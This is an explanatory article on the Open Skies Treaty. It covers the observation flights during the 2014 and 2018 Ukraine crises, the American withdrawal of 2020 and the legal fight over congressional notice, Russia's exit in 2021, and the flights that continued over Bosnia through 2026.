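Graef told the Bulletin that the flights also put officers from both sides "together in one plane", which satellites could not replicate. It is hard to measure how much confidence this built. The April 2014 flight, a month after Russia annexed Crimea, went smoothly with Russians and Americans on the same aircraft, but it did not change Russian policy toward Ukraine.

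### What 30 centimeters can show

At the treaty's resolution limit, an analyst can count and sort large equipment in the open. According to SWP, the sensors can distinguish battle tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and other armored vehicles, artillery, aircraft, helicopters and types of missile. The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021) gives a similar but shorter list. In 1993, the Senate Intelligence Committee was more cautious about whether analysts could tell one model of tank from another.

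The treaty limits cameras to a resolution of 30 centimeters. A tank's hull is roughly 7 meters long and 3.5 meters wide, or about 23 by 12 of these 30-centimeter units, which is enough to make out a turret and a gun. A person seen from above is less than two units across and appears as a speck at best. An observation flight could therefore find a tank company in a field but could not read a soldier's insignia.

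BITS notes that the route was filed a day before the flight, which gave the host enough time to cover sensitive equipment, but that everything in the open remained visible. A battalion's tanks are harder to hide than a single new missile launcher, so the flights were better at detecting large deployments than at finding individual weapons.

### The flights of spring 2014

In March 2014, with Russian forces in control of Crimea, Ukraine asked for two "extraordinary" flights over its own territory to find out whether those forces had moved further. Extraordinary flights fall outside the annual quotas, and no member had used one since the treaty took effect. *Ukraine Crisis Has Triggered Unprecedented Spying From the Sky* (Koren, 2014) gives most of the details of the early flights. The table also includes the Czech-American flight.

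| Date (2014) | Observers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Sweden, with Norway, Belgium and Britain | Ukraine, from Kyiv to Odesa |
| 14 March | United States, with Canada and Estonia | Ukraine, along the Russian border |
| Week of 17 March | Ukraine, with one American and one Canadian | Russia, near the Ukrainian border |
| 24 March | United States and Germany | The Russia–Ukraine border |
| 21–25 April | United States and Czech Republic | Russia, along the Ukrainian border |

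Ukraine's own flight over Russia took longer to arrange. Ukraine applied on 11 March to fly between 17 and 21 March. Sergei Ryzhkov, the Russian official in charge, said Moscow had asked Ukraine to pay for fuel, food and lodging in advance because Russia had no budget for an extra mission. Ukraine paid on 19 March, and its 16 inspectors were due at Kubinka on 20 March (Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian inspection mission to arrive at Russia's Kubinka airfield on Thursday* (2014)). Russia had nine days' notice instead of the usual three, though Ukraine still did not have to reveal its route until its inspectors arrived.

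The flight on 24 March produced the clearest result. According to Koren, its images helped confirm Russian military activity that Moscow had denied at Belgorod, Boguchar and Rostov. The images went to the treaty's members. The picture at the top of Koren's article, which shows Russian artillery at a camp near the border on 27 March, is a commercial satellite image that NATO released. Treaty images had a larger role in private diplomacy. Mattis later wrote that they were "a key visual aid" in American talks with allies and Russia about the crisis.

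Western states made 22 flights over western Russia and Ukraine between March and July, according to SWP. The Russian Foreign Ministry counted 19 that summer and said they "convincingly proved" that there was no build-up on the border. The two sides cited the flights as evidence for opposite claims, and the treaty had no procedure for settling the dispute.

The Western claim is easier to support. A photograph of armored vehicles in a field shows that they were there that day, but a flight covers only one strip, so photographs of empty ground do not rule out vehicles nearby. Because Russia kept forces in its border regions in peacetime, observers needed earlier images of the same places to show an increase, and years of routine flights had supplied them. The photographs could not show whether Russia intended to invade, or whether men without insignia in eastern Ukraine were Russian soldiers.

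The flights did not cover Crimea itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies Survives Tension*, citing the newspaper Stars and Stripes, mentions three American flights that year over Crimea and eastern Ukraine. The reference to Crimea is probably loose wording, since the other members refused to fly there on Russian terms.

### The flight after the Kerch Strait clash

On 25 November 2018, Russian vessels rammed and fired on Ukrainian naval ships near the Kerch Strait, which connects the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov. Russia captured the crews. The arms control directorate of Ukraine's General Staff requested an extraordinary flight, and on 6 December an American OC-135B flew over Ukraine with observers from the United States, Canada, Germany, France, Britain, Romania and Ukraine.

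Accounts of the route differ. Arms Control Today places the flight over eastern Ukraine, and SWP writes that the flight assessed "the area of tension". A Pentagon spokesman told the Associated Press that it covered an uncontested part of the country (Burns (2018)). The War Zone's *USAF Flies Sudden Open Skies Recon Flight Over Ukraine* (2018) says the Pentagon would not name the areas, which reportedly excluded Crimea and other disputed territory. The spokesman's description is the most direct, and it doesn't rule out a route over government-held eastern Ukraine.

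On that route, the aircraft could not have photographed the new air defense missiles Russia had sent to Crimea. The War Zone suggests that the aircraft might have spotted Russian forces massing near the border if it flew close enough. The flight could not have settled the dispute over the clash, since the ships were no longer there. The Ukrainian government had already released video and radio recordings that were much better evidence of what had happened at sea.

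The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Statement on Open Skies Flight Over Ukraine* says the flight was timed "to reaffirm U.S. commitment to Ukraine and other partner nations" and mentions no findings. Bell and Wier describe the flight as a way to collect "shareable, incontrovertible imagery", and treaty members could request the images. But the Pentagon released none with its announcement, and the visible result was an American aircraft flying over Ukraine, with officers from seven countries on board, eleven days after the clash.

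## The American withdrawal of 2020

Less than a year after the special flight over Ukraine, the Trump administration was preparing to leave the treaty. The first public warning came on 7 October 2019, when Eliot Engel, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released a letter urging the national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, against such a "reckless action". The Arms Control Association noted that Engel did not say where he had heard of the plan. *U.S. Lawmaker Calls White House Plan To Withdraw From Open Skies Treaty* (Eckel, 2019) reported that the White House and the Pentagon had no immediate comment. On 9 October, the journalist Fred Kaplan wrote that O'Brien's predecessor, John Bolton, had pushed for withdrawal before he left office in September.

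### From the first reports to the exit

Senior officials later said that Trump ordered a review of the treaty's costs and benefits that autumn, and that after eight months it showed that membership no longer served American interests (TRT World). But The Washington Times (2020) reports that Trump privately approved the withdrawal in November 2019. If so, most of the review took place after his decision.

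At a NATO meeting in Brussels in mid-November 2019, American officials asked the allies to assess the treaty's benefits and risks, but also called it "a danger to our national security" and said "We get nothing out" of it, according to *Trump Officials Threaten Open Skies Treaty* (Reif and Bugos, 2020). The administration followed up with a written questionnaire in early 2020. The allies supported continued American membership throughout.

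Members of Congress also struggled to learn what the administration intended. On 19 November 2019, a House subcommittee and the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe held a joint hearing on the treaty's importance. Three days later, Engel and Adam Smith, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, accused the administration of "stonewalling" (Rep. Panetta's office, *Democrats push White House on plans to exit Open Skies Treaty*, 2019). In April 2020, the Guardian reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Defense Secretary Mark Esper had decided to go ahead with the withdrawal (Reif and Bugos, *Future of Open Skies Remains Bleak*, 2020).

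Pompeo announced the withdrawal on 21 May 2020 and gave formal notice the next day. The members held the required conference online on 6 July. On 12 November, Peter Jones, the historian of the negotiations, who had represented Canada at them, proposed that the remaining members pause the treaty one minute before midnight on 21 November. The notice period would then still have been running when Joe Biden, who had just won the presidential election, took office, and he could have cancelled the withdrawal. Diplomats in Vienna reportedly discussed the idea but did not adopt it.

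The United States left the treaty on 22 November. A senior official told The Wall Street Journal that the government had already started "liquidating the equipment", meaning the two observation aircraft, but an Air Force official said two days after the exit that there was no final decision about them (Reif and Bugos (2020), in *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*).

### The law requiring notice to Congress

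The treaty required only six months' notice of withdrawal, but Congress had added a longer wait. In 2019, the House Armed Services Committee proposed to bar spending on a withdrawal unless the secretaries of state and defense certified either that Russia was in material breach and not correcting it, and that all other members agreed, or that leaving was in the best interests of American security and the other members had been consulted. The Justice Department objected that only the president could decide to leave a treaty.

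The compromise was Section 1234(a) of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020, the annual defense policy law. It required the two secretaries to tell Congress, at least 120 days before notifying the treaty's members, that withdrawal was in the best interests of national security and that they had consulted the other members. When Trump signed the law on 20 December 2019, he said he would apply such provisions only where feasible and consistent with his exclusive powers over foreign affairs.

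Together, the two waiting periods came to about ten months. If Pompeo had notified Congress on 22 May 2020, he could not have given notice under the treaty until 19 September, and the United States would have left on 19 March 2021, two months after the presidential inauguration. To leave before the inauguration, he would have had to notify Congress by 22 March 2020, and Lawfare pointed out in April that it was already too late.

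Pompeo and Esper instead wrote to Congress on 22 May, the day of the notice. They confirmed both points the law required, but said Trump had determined that waiting another 120 days would be contrary to national security. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the Justice Department opinion behind this decision, summarizes their letter without explaining why the four months mattered. As a result of the decision, the withdrawal took effect before the winner of the November election could stop it.

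The opinion argues that the president has the sole authority to carry out treaties and speak for the country abroad. It reasons that using a treaty's withdrawal clause involves both, so Congress cannot make him wait. The office also says it knows of no case in which Congress kept a treaty in force against a president's wishes. It still advised Trump to observe the waiting period as a courtesy to Congress, as far as his diplomatic aims allowed.

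The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021) finds this less certain. The opinion relies heavily on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that only the president can recognize foreign states. But the court declined to give the president exclusive authority over diplomacy in general, and a law that delays a message does not force him to contradict himself. In 1979, the court dismissed a challenge to President Jimmy Carter's termination of the defense treaty with Taiwan, without deciding who was right. Congress had not passed a law restricting Carter, whereas Arms Control Wonk (2020) describes Open Skies as a direct clash between a statute and a presidential withdrawal.

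Engel and other Democrats said the administration had broken the law. No court had endorsed the Justice Department's position by May 2021, but the department's opinions bind the executive branch. This opinion remains relevant because a 2023 law forbids a president to withdraw from NATO without congressional approval (Congressional Research Service, *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*, 2026).

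### Russian violations as the main reason

On 21 May Trump said, "Russia didn't adhere to the treaty, so until they adhere, we will pull out" (Washington Examiner's *Trump’s decision to withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*). Senior officials also called Russia's violations the main reason for withdrawing. Pompeo cited Russia's restrictions on flights near the Georgian border and over Kaliningrad, its refusal of a flight over a 2019 military exercise, and its designation of an airfield in Crimea. He said he would not preserve an "empty façade of cooperation".

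Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, put the complaint more carefully, telling reporters that Russia let observers see everything except what it did not wish them to see, and that such selective limits defeated the treaty's purpose (Good Morning America). This fits the refusal over the 2019 exercise well, but it fits Kaliningrad less well, since observers there could still choose any base. O'Brien went much further, claiming on Fox News that the treaty meant "open skies" for Russia over the United States and "closed skies" for the United States over Russia (The Nation's *Withdrawing From Open Skies Puts the US at Odds With the World*). But flight records show that the United States flew over Russia far more often than Russia flew over the United States.

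Pompeo offered to reconsider if Russia returned to "full compliance" within the six months. When a reporter asked Ford what Russia would have to do, he answered, "that's a fact pattern we'll have to deal with when we encounter it" (Reif and Bugos (2020), in *U.S. to Withdraw From Open Skies Treaty*). Russia could have lifted the Kaliningrad sublimit in a day, but the complaints about Georgia and Crimea were harder to resolve. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) notes that they were part of disputes that went beyond the treaty.

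In February, Russia allowed the slightly longer Kaliningrad flight, and in March the American ambassador James Gilmore said Russia had also promised not to deny future flights over major exercises. Neither concession changed Russia's legal position, and the pandemic stopped the flights before observers could test the promise. Good Authority still took both concessions as signs that the treaty's own procedures were slowly working.

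Trump predicted that Russia would "come back and want to make a deal", but it did not do so over Open Skies, and Pompeo said on the day of the exit that Russia was still in noncompliance. This casts some doubt on the claim that Russia gained so much from the flights, because the prospect of losing a critical source of intelligence should have given Washington strong leverage. However, Moscow may have doubted that any concession would be enough, especially as Pompeo had said that without the allies' attachment to the treaty "we would likely have exited long ago" (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

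The violations were also an odd reason for the United States to give up its own flights, since Russia's limits had restricted only part of some American missions and withdrawal ended all of them. The counterargument is that a treaty without consequences for violations invites more of them. The United States had tried to impose consequences while staying in the treaty through its 2017 countermeasures, but these had not changed Russia's position on Kaliningrad.

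### Russian collection and the flight over Bedminster

The second reason was how Russia used its own flights. Pompeo said that Moscow "appears to use" the images to plan attacks with precision-guided conventional weapons on critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. Ford said he was "not at liberty" to give details and conceded that this was "not a violation per se", though he called it "deeply corrosive" to confidence. O'Brien said on television that photographing civilian infrastructure did violate the treaty. Ford was right that it did not, since the treaty does not limit what observers may photograph.

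Canfil adds that the United States seems never to have raised the matter in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, and that it could have proposed an amendment. The commission's proceedings are confidential, so outsiders cannot be certain that the matter was never raised. An amendment would have needed Russia's consent and had little chance of passing. But raising the complaint would have had no downside and would have left a record that allies could assess.

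The best-known Russian flight was on 9 August 2017, when a Tu-154 flew low over Washington, past the Capitol and the Pentagon. The Capitol Police warned in advance that an "authorized low-altitude aircraft" would enter restricted airspace. The government had cleared the flight, an American escort team flew on board such missions, and the host received a copy of the images (the Associated Press' *Russian Surveillance Plane Makes Low-Flying Pass of Capitol and Pentagon* (2017)). Tracking data put the plane at about 3,700 feet (1,130 meters) over the city center, and it was allowed to enter the closed zone around the White House (UNIAN's *CNN*). It then made several passes over Bedminster, New Jersey, where Trump was staying at his golf club (WNYC's *A Russian Spy Plane Could Follow Trump to Manhattan* (2017)).

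The low altitude made the flight look more threatening than it was. Each camera had a certified minimum altitude, so flying low could not make the images sharper than the treaty allowed. Politico reporter Ali Watkins told WNYC that the flight was in theory not a huge security risk.

Tim Morrison, who had worked on Trump's National Security Council, gave the flight a larger role in *Russia Flouts Another Treaty. So We're Leaving It*, an article for The New York Times in May 2020. He wrote that when Russia photographed the White House and the president's "summer retreat", "the administration took notice". Canfil reads this as a hint that the real offense was much narrower than the official one. The flight may have shaped Trump's attitude to the treaty, but Morrison does not claim that it was the deciding reason for the withdrawal, and the United States had already declared Russia in violation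 on 20 June 2017, seven weeks before the flight.

His main argument is that arms control is a means to security and the treaty existed to build confidence, so a member that uses the flights to find targets has turned the treaty against the others. He thinks Europeans underrate the problem because most of them have no nuclear command systems or similar sites to protect. That may explain some of the difference in views, but the other members, mostly European, accepted about seven Russian flights for every one over American territory, and most of them still preferred to stay in the treaty. NATO also questioned the American claim about targeting when officials presented it in 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

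### Satellite images and the price of aircraft

Officials also said the United States could get the same images faster and more cheaply from its own or commercial satellites. Morrison said the allies, too, could buy images that were inexpensive, unclassified and easy to share. Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who led the campaign against the treaty, called it "as outdated and irrelevant as the VHS recorder".

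The United States learned little from the flights, as expected. When the Senate considered the treaty in 1993, its Foreign Relations Committee expected "marginal direct benefit to the United States", and its Armed Services Committee called the overall balance of cost and benefit "questionable". The Senate approved the treaty anyway, after the Foreign Relations Committee judged that it was unlikely to endanger national security. Because the Senate had accepted a small American gain from the start, the case for leaving had to rest on something that had changed since, such as Russia's conduct, Russia's gain or the cost.

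The cost of the two aging observation aircraft had changed the most. Congress had provided $41.5 million toward replacing them in fiscal year 2020, and the Air Force planned to ask for $76 million more the next year. Together, these sums were less than 0.02 percent of an annual defense budget of more than $700 billion. Esper froze the $41.5 million in March 2020, pending a decision on the treaty. After the exit, the senior official who spoke to The Wall Street Journal said the old planes were "cost-prohibitive for us to maintain", which was a reason to scrap them once the United States had no more flights to make.

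Cotton said he was "particularly heartened" by the saving from withdrawal. He had argued in December 2019 that the money would be better spent on equipment for combat troops. Two Republican defenders of the treaty had a local interest in it. Don Bacon, who called the withdrawal a "mistake", represented the Nebraska district with the base where the treaty aircraft were stationed. Senator Deb Fischer, also of Nebraska, had praised the treaty and its funding in 2018.

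### The case for staying

General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 26 September 2017 that he preferred to keep the treaty "on balance", but not "if the Russians aren't complying". Senator Tom Cotton then asked whether Russia benefited more from the flights, given that American satellites were so much better. Dunford replied that others had made that argument and that he found it "compelling".

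Canfil cites Dunford's support for the treaty as evidence that it was still useful. The Office of Legal Counsel cites his condition and his remark on Russia's gain, but leaves out his preference for keeping the treaty. His testimony as a whole favored staying while diplomacy had a chance, even though he believed Russia gained more. By his own test, Russia's continued limits in 2020 counted toward leaving. He did not say how much noncompliance would justify leaving, or how long to give diplomacy.

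European governments agreed with Washington about Russia's violations but not about withdrawing. In a joint statement, twelve of them, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, said they shared the American concerns but regretted the withdrawal, and called the treaty "functioning and useful". The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said that Germany, France, Poland and Britain had repeatedly told Pompeo that Russia's conduct did not justify leaving. Poland was less critical in public and said that efforts to bring Russia back into compliance had failed. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said Russian restrictions had undermined the treaty and noted that the United States was following the treaty's rules for withdrawal. No ally announced that it would also withdraw.

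Sixteen retired European commanders and defense ministers had warned on 12 May that after an American exit, Russia could still fly over American forces in Europe, while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. Davis reports that the signatories included a former head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, who had an interest in the treaty's survival. But Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, also made this point.

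The former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and the former senator Sam Nunn stressed what the United States would lose, pointing to its large lead over Russia in flights and to more than 500 additional flights by other members (*Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on U.S. Withdrawal*). Michael Hayden, who had run both the CIA and the National Security Agency, called the decision "insane". He knew what American satellites could see, so he probably didn't think the images were irreplaceable for Washington, but his actual objection isn't clear from that one word.

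In *The Open Skies Treaty Bites the Dust*, Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst who had defended Russia's digital cameras, argued that the American exit suited Putin because it rid him of flights with Americans, Ukrainians and Georgians on board and set Washington against its allies. If he was right, Russia gained something from the American withdrawal as well as from the American membership that Pompeo complained about.

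Most Democrats on the relevant committees opposed the withdrawal, and in April senior Democrats accused Trump of "ramming" the decision through during the pandemic. Leading Republicans supported the withdrawal, including Jim Risch, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

### The offer to share American images

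The administration acknowledged that the allies would lose something. Pompeo and Esper told Congress that their consultations were meant partly to prepare for "providing overhead imagery to fill any gaps". The Pentagon said it would "explore options" for providing the imagery. Officials described this as a proposal still in progress, so on the day of the announcement the allies did not know what they would get in return.

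American satellites could match the sharpness of the lost images and probably see more places more often, but they would not give the allies an independent source, because Washington would choose what to release. Russia could also dismiss the images as American propaganda, since its officials would not be present when they were taken, as they were on treaty flights. The United States might have avoided secrecy problems by buying commercial images for the allies, but the allies could have bought those themselves.

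The offer also weakens the claim that the United States got "nothing" from the treaty. If replacing the images was worth the trouble, then having allies who could see Russia for themselves was worth something to Washington, even when American analysts learned nothing new from the pictures. Congress was evidently unsure about the gap left by the withdrawal, and its next defense law ordered the secretaries to report by March 2021 on the security consequences.

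### Whether the treaty could be both dangerous and useless

Canfil's complaint about digital sensors and Google Earth was part of his broader criticism that the treaty's opponents could not decide on one argument. He concluded that the treaty was neither "too useful" nor "useless".

The treaty could, without contradiction, be both useless and dangerous to the United States if Russia learned much more from the flights than the United States did. Suppose that each country's flights photograph 100 important sites in the other. American satellites have already taken recent pictures of 98 of the Russian sites, and Russian satellites have taken recent pictures of 60 of the American ones. The flights then add pictures of 2 sites for the United States and 40 for Russia. These numbers are invented, but Cotton's question to Dunford relied on the same reasoning. Pompeo and Esper's letter to Congress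 also argued that the flights gave the United States no intelligence benefit and gave Russia valuable intelligence.

The contradiction arises when officials argue that commercial satellites can replace the flights. Suppose that companies sell equally good pictures of 95 of the 100 American sites. Russia can buy them, so the flights add at most 5 sites, however poor its own satellites are. In the same article, Morrison tells the allies that cheap commercial images can replace the flights and warns that the flights give Russia a significant advantage. If clouds, fixed orbits or delays make commercial images a poor substitute for the flights, that is true for Poland as well as Russia.

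Morrison's position could still hold if Russia had less access to commercial imagery than American allies did. American companies might refuse to sell to Russia, or Russia might not want to show a foreign company which sites interested it. Morrison does not make this argument, and officials did not say publicly how much imagery Russia could buy. The amount mattered because the risk from the flights depended on what Russia could already see. According to the Congressional Research Service, analysts in 1992 saw little danger because they thought Russia's satellites already collected more detail than the flights would, while later warnings assumed that those satellites had weaknesses that better cameras on the flights could make up for.

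To justify leaving, the administration needed evidence on four separate points.

| What the American case required | Public evidence by November 2020 |
|---|---|
| The flights told the United States little | Good: the Senate's findings in 1993 and the quality of American satellites |
| They told Russia much that it could not learn otherwise | Partial: warnings from senior officers, without examples or a comparison with commercial images |
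| Russia used the images to plan attacks | Weak: Pompeo's "appears to", which Ford declined to explain |
| Leaving would reduce the danger | Mixed: flights over the United States would end, but flights over Europe could go on |

On the second point, the officers' testimony deserves some weight because they had access to secret reports. But Vice Admiral Benedict had the same kind of access and saw "only incremental value" for Russia. Dunford, who found the argument compelling, was answering a senator's question and added no evidence. The classified material may have been stronger, but NATO members could have received at least some of it, and the allies still did not find the case persuasive enough to support withdrawal.

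The fourth point is the hardest for the administration to answer, because Pompeo had said that Russia was choosing targets in Europe as well as in the United States. Withdrawal did not stop Russian flights over ports, power stations and American bases in Europe. It protected American territory from a handful of flights a year, while satellites continued to pass overhead.

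## Russia's exit and the flights since

Before the American exit took effect, Russia objected that it would lose its flights over the United States while American allies could go on photographing Russia and pass the pictures to Washington. On 12 November 2020, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov set two conditions for staying in the treaty, which Reif and Bugos quote. The remaining members had to guarantee in writing that Russia could fly over all of their territory, including any American bases there, and they had to commit not to send data from flights over Russia to the United States.

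### The ultimatum of December 2020

A Russian official claimed on television that Washington was asking its allies to sign documents binding them to share their images of Russia and to keep Russian aircraft away from American bases in Europe (TASS). The other treaty members rejected the allegation, and the public evidence for it consists of statements by Russian officials.

According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia submitted a draft decision to the treaty's commission in Vienna on 11 December 2020. (The Carnegie Endowment dates the draft to November.) The draft would tighten the rules on data and restate the right to observe all national territory. The members agreed to discuss it on 25 January 2021. But on 22 December, the Russian Foreign Ministry demanded in a note that they accept the draft in legally binding form by 1 January, or Russia would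 begin to withdraw.

On 30 December, the foreign ministers of 16 European members, including Germany and France, refused the ultimatum and offered to continue the talks in the commission. Several other members sent similar replies, and some did not answer. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the assurances would have added nothing to what the treaty already required. It also blames the Europeans for waiting, perhaps in the hope that Joe Biden would rejoin or that Moscow would back down. Ten days over Christmas was too little time to negotiate a binding text, but the members could have jointly stated the two principles in their own words without giving up much. Russia's response would have shown whether Moscow wanted the assurance.

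### Why the promise about images was hard to check

Russia could easily have checked the promise about bases. It could, for example, have filed a mission plan that crossed an American base in Germany. If Germany had refused the flight, it would have had to explain the refusal to every member within seven days.

Russia had no such way to check the promise about images. Treaty inspectors examine aircraft and cameras, but nobody tracks a picture after it reaches a defense ministry. After the American exit, 32 other members could request copies of pictures of Russia, and most of them exchanged intelligence with the United States through NATO. A member could mark each copy differently so that Russia could trace a leak, but this would work only if Russia obtained the leaked copy, and it would not catch an analyst who passed on a written summary. If Russia learned of a leak from its own spies, it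 might have to expose them to prove it. The commission could not have ruled on the evidence without the accused member's consent.

A leak to Washington would probably have done Russia little military harm. American satellites already took sharper pictures, and Russia received a copy of everything observers photographed over its territory, so it could work out what Washington might see.

The more serious objection was about reciprocity. Russian officials said for months that they might stay if the United States came back, even though it would then have had an open right to the same pictures. So their complaint was that the United States might see Russia from the air without opening its own territory. The Carnegie Endowment treats this as a concern for equal political status more than for security. Even so, the treaty's basic bargain was that members opened their territory to one another, and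 a country that leaves but keeps receiving pictures through its allies escapes its half.

### The American decision and the Russian exit

On 15 January 2021, the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that it was starting domestic procedures to withdraw, saying that the American exit had "destroyed the balance of interests" among the members (Arms Control Today's *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty* (2021)). Konstantin Gavrilov, who led the Russian delegation in Vienna, gave Washington until the summer to decide whether to return. Russia also said it would accept no special procedure to make that return easier, and it could have blocked one in the commission, which acts by consensus.

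Biden had called Trump's withdrawal "short-sighted" during the campaign, according to Isachenkov's *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty* (2021). He nominated supporters of the treaty, including Alexandra Bell, to senior posts in the State Department. But rejoining in the ordinary way required approval from two-thirds of the Senate, where Democrats and their allies held only half the seats. Graef writes that Biden could instead have bypassed the Senate, which would have set a legal precedent, or challenged the legality of Trump's withdrawal.

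By the end of March, the State Department was telling allies that rejoining a treaty Russia continued to violate would send the "wrong message" and weaken the American position on arms control more broadly. On 27 May, the administration told Russia that the United States would not return.

The Air Force had already confirmed on 3 April that it would retire its two OC-135B observation aircraft and fly them to storage in Arizona in May and June, while the State Department still said it had made no final decision on the treaty. Losing the aircraft made a return more expensive but did not rule it out, since a member can borrow an aircraft or join another state's mission, as Germany did for two decades. It was a smaller obstacle than the votes in the Senate, though the United States would have lost its wide-strip panoramic cameras until it could pay for a replacement and have it certified, and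 the Pentagon had already frozen the replacement money.

Putin sent the withdrawal bill to the Duma on 9 May 2021, and the deputies passed it unanimously on 19 May, eight days before Washington announced its decision. The upper house approved it on 2 June and Putin signed it on 7 June. On 10 June, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said the chapter of Russian participation was "closed forever" (Arms Control Today's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*). Russia sent its formal notice on 18 June. The members held the required conference online on 20 July, where Ryabkov told them that Russia would not reconsider. The exit took effect on 18 December.

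According to Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021), issued that day, Russia had made 646 of the 1,580 flights under the treaty and accepted 449. That is about 38 a year over the 17 years with regular flights, close to the maximum of 42 that Russia shared with Belarus. Only about one Russian flight in eight had gone over American territory, so Russia lost about an eighth of its flights when the United States left, and gave up the rest by withdrawing too. The loss of pictures of the United States therefore cannot explain the decision by itself.

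The ministry also said that the area covered by the treaty would shrink by about 80 percent without Russia and the United States. Belarus has repeated this figure, which seems to leave out Canada. Russia and the United States cover about 27 million square kilometers, and the other members cover about 16 million excluding Greenland, 10 million of it in Canada, so the actual loss was about 60 percent. The size of the area mattered less to Europeans than that Russia was the country they most wanted to observe.

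### The missing flights before February 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, 68 days after it left the treaty. Its formal exit removed few flights, because foreign teams had already lost most of their access. The members had suspended flights in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Graef reports that by the end of that year Russia had stopped making its own flights and had imposed quarantine rules on foreign inspectors that essentially ruled out timely missions. Quarantine rules were still disrupting the treaty at the end of 2021.

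Russia still allowed some ground inspections. Norwegian officers visited a Northern Fleet brigade's range on the Kola Peninsula on 7 December 2021 (The Barents Observer's *Russia leaves Open Skies Treaty, but on-ground arms inspections continue* (2021)). About a month before the invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended inspections under the Vienna Document, an agreement among European and North American states on sharing military information and allowing visits, and again cited the pandemic (SWP (2025)).

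Russia's military buildup was visible without the flights. SWP counts the concentration of troops near the border among the signs of the coming invasion, and commercial satellite companies published pictures of the camps. European governments disagreed mainly about whether Putin would use those forces, which aerial photographs could not show. In 2014, Western and Russian officials had drawn opposite conclusions from the same series of flights.

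The treaty also still applied to Belarus and Ukraine, where flights might have helped. Belarus, from which Russian columns drove toward Kyiv, had decided neither to make nor to accept flights in 2022. Ukraine could still invite observers to fly along its own side of the border, as it had in 2014 and 2018. Its Foreign Ministry had called the flights and the exchange of data with partners important for assessing the military situation (Ukrinform's *Ukraine to continue to participate in Treaty on Open Skies*).

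European governments lost the chance to take their own pictures with Russian officers on board. Such pictures might have persuaded officials who distrusted American warnings after the Iraq war, but there is no way to test this. Russia might also have refused or diverted the flights, as it did over the Orenburg exercise in 2019. A refusal would have been a warning, but the suspension of ground inspections gave governments a similar warning anyway.

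The sequence of events only weakly suggests that Russia left to hide its preparations for invading Ukraine. Russia began withdrawing more than a year before the invasion and said until May 2021 that it would reconsider if the United States returned. But it risked little by offering this, since an American return was unlikely.

### The treaty with 32 members

Of the treaty's 32 remaining members, 28 now belong to NATO, and NATO countries do not use their quotas on each other. The other four are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Unarmed observation aircraft cannot fly over a war zone, which excludes Ukraine, and Belarus has been closed in practice. This leaves Bosnia and Georgia for a NATO member that wants to use its quota.

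The treaty barely survived the first winter after Russia's exit. At the end of 2021, the members had not agreed on flights for 2022, partly because some had applied to fly over Russia despite its notice of withdrawal. Sweden stopped leasing its aircraft to other members, and Graef warned that flights over friendly countries might cost more than they were worth. Canada had made more than half of its flights over Russia and Belarus.

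Germany and Romania nevertheless finished their new digital systems. By July 2025, the members were using three aircraft: a German Airbus A319 and a Romanian An-30 with digital sensors, and a Turkish CN-235 that still used film. *The Spanish Verification Unit Participates in an 'Open Skies' Observation Flight* (Spanish Defence Staff, 2025) describes a mission over Bosnia that month. Portugal led the mission aboard the Romanian aircraft, with officers from Spain, Romania and the Benelux countries. Bosnian inspectors checked the aircraft and its sensors beforehand. The team then flew 711.5 kilometers in one segment and took 600 images, mostly of military installations. It processed them in Sarajevo, and every participating country received a copy.

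The Bosnian defense ministry announced at least three more flights for 2026, in notices that Avaz (2026) and the broadcaster RTV Slon published. RTV Slon reported the Turkish flight in *Ministarstvo odbrane BiH najavilo nadzorni let od 15. do 19. juna* (2026) and the Romanian one in a later notice (2026).

| Announced dates (2026) | Aircraft | Other countries taking part |
|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | German A319 | Croatia, France, Czech Republic, Hungary |
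| 15–19 June | Turkish air force aircraft | United Kingdom, Slovakia |
| 7–11 September | Romanian An-30 | Benelux countries, Spain, Portugal |

The ministry told residents each time that they had no reason for concern. The European Union has kept peacekeeping troops in Bosnia since 2004, so the visiting governments probably learn little from the pictures that they could not learn on the ground. But the flights keep crews and inspectors in practice and certified cameras in use. If Russia and the West wanted mutual flights again after the war, they would have working procedures to start from, whereas the 1992 treaty took ten years to enter into force. Some members have also used the aircraft outside the treaty. Germany used its new A319 to photograph the floods in the west of the country in July 2021.

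Belarus is the member that the others would have the most reason to observe, but its participation is largely nominal. It relied on Russian observation aircraft and has none of its own, and the treaty's documents had specified airfields and entry points for Russia but not for Belarus. Vasily Pavlov, a Belarusian diplomat, told the members in October 2025 that Germany and Romania had refused even to discuss leasing Belarus an aircraft, and that NATO states had closed their airspace to it (BelTA's *MFA* (2025)). He said Belarus was staying to preserve the treaty as part of a wider system of agreements, not because the treaty served Belarusian interests. The refusal to lease gives Belarus a fair complaint about its right to make flights, but it does not explain why Belarus accepted none in 2022, since other members had their own aircraft.

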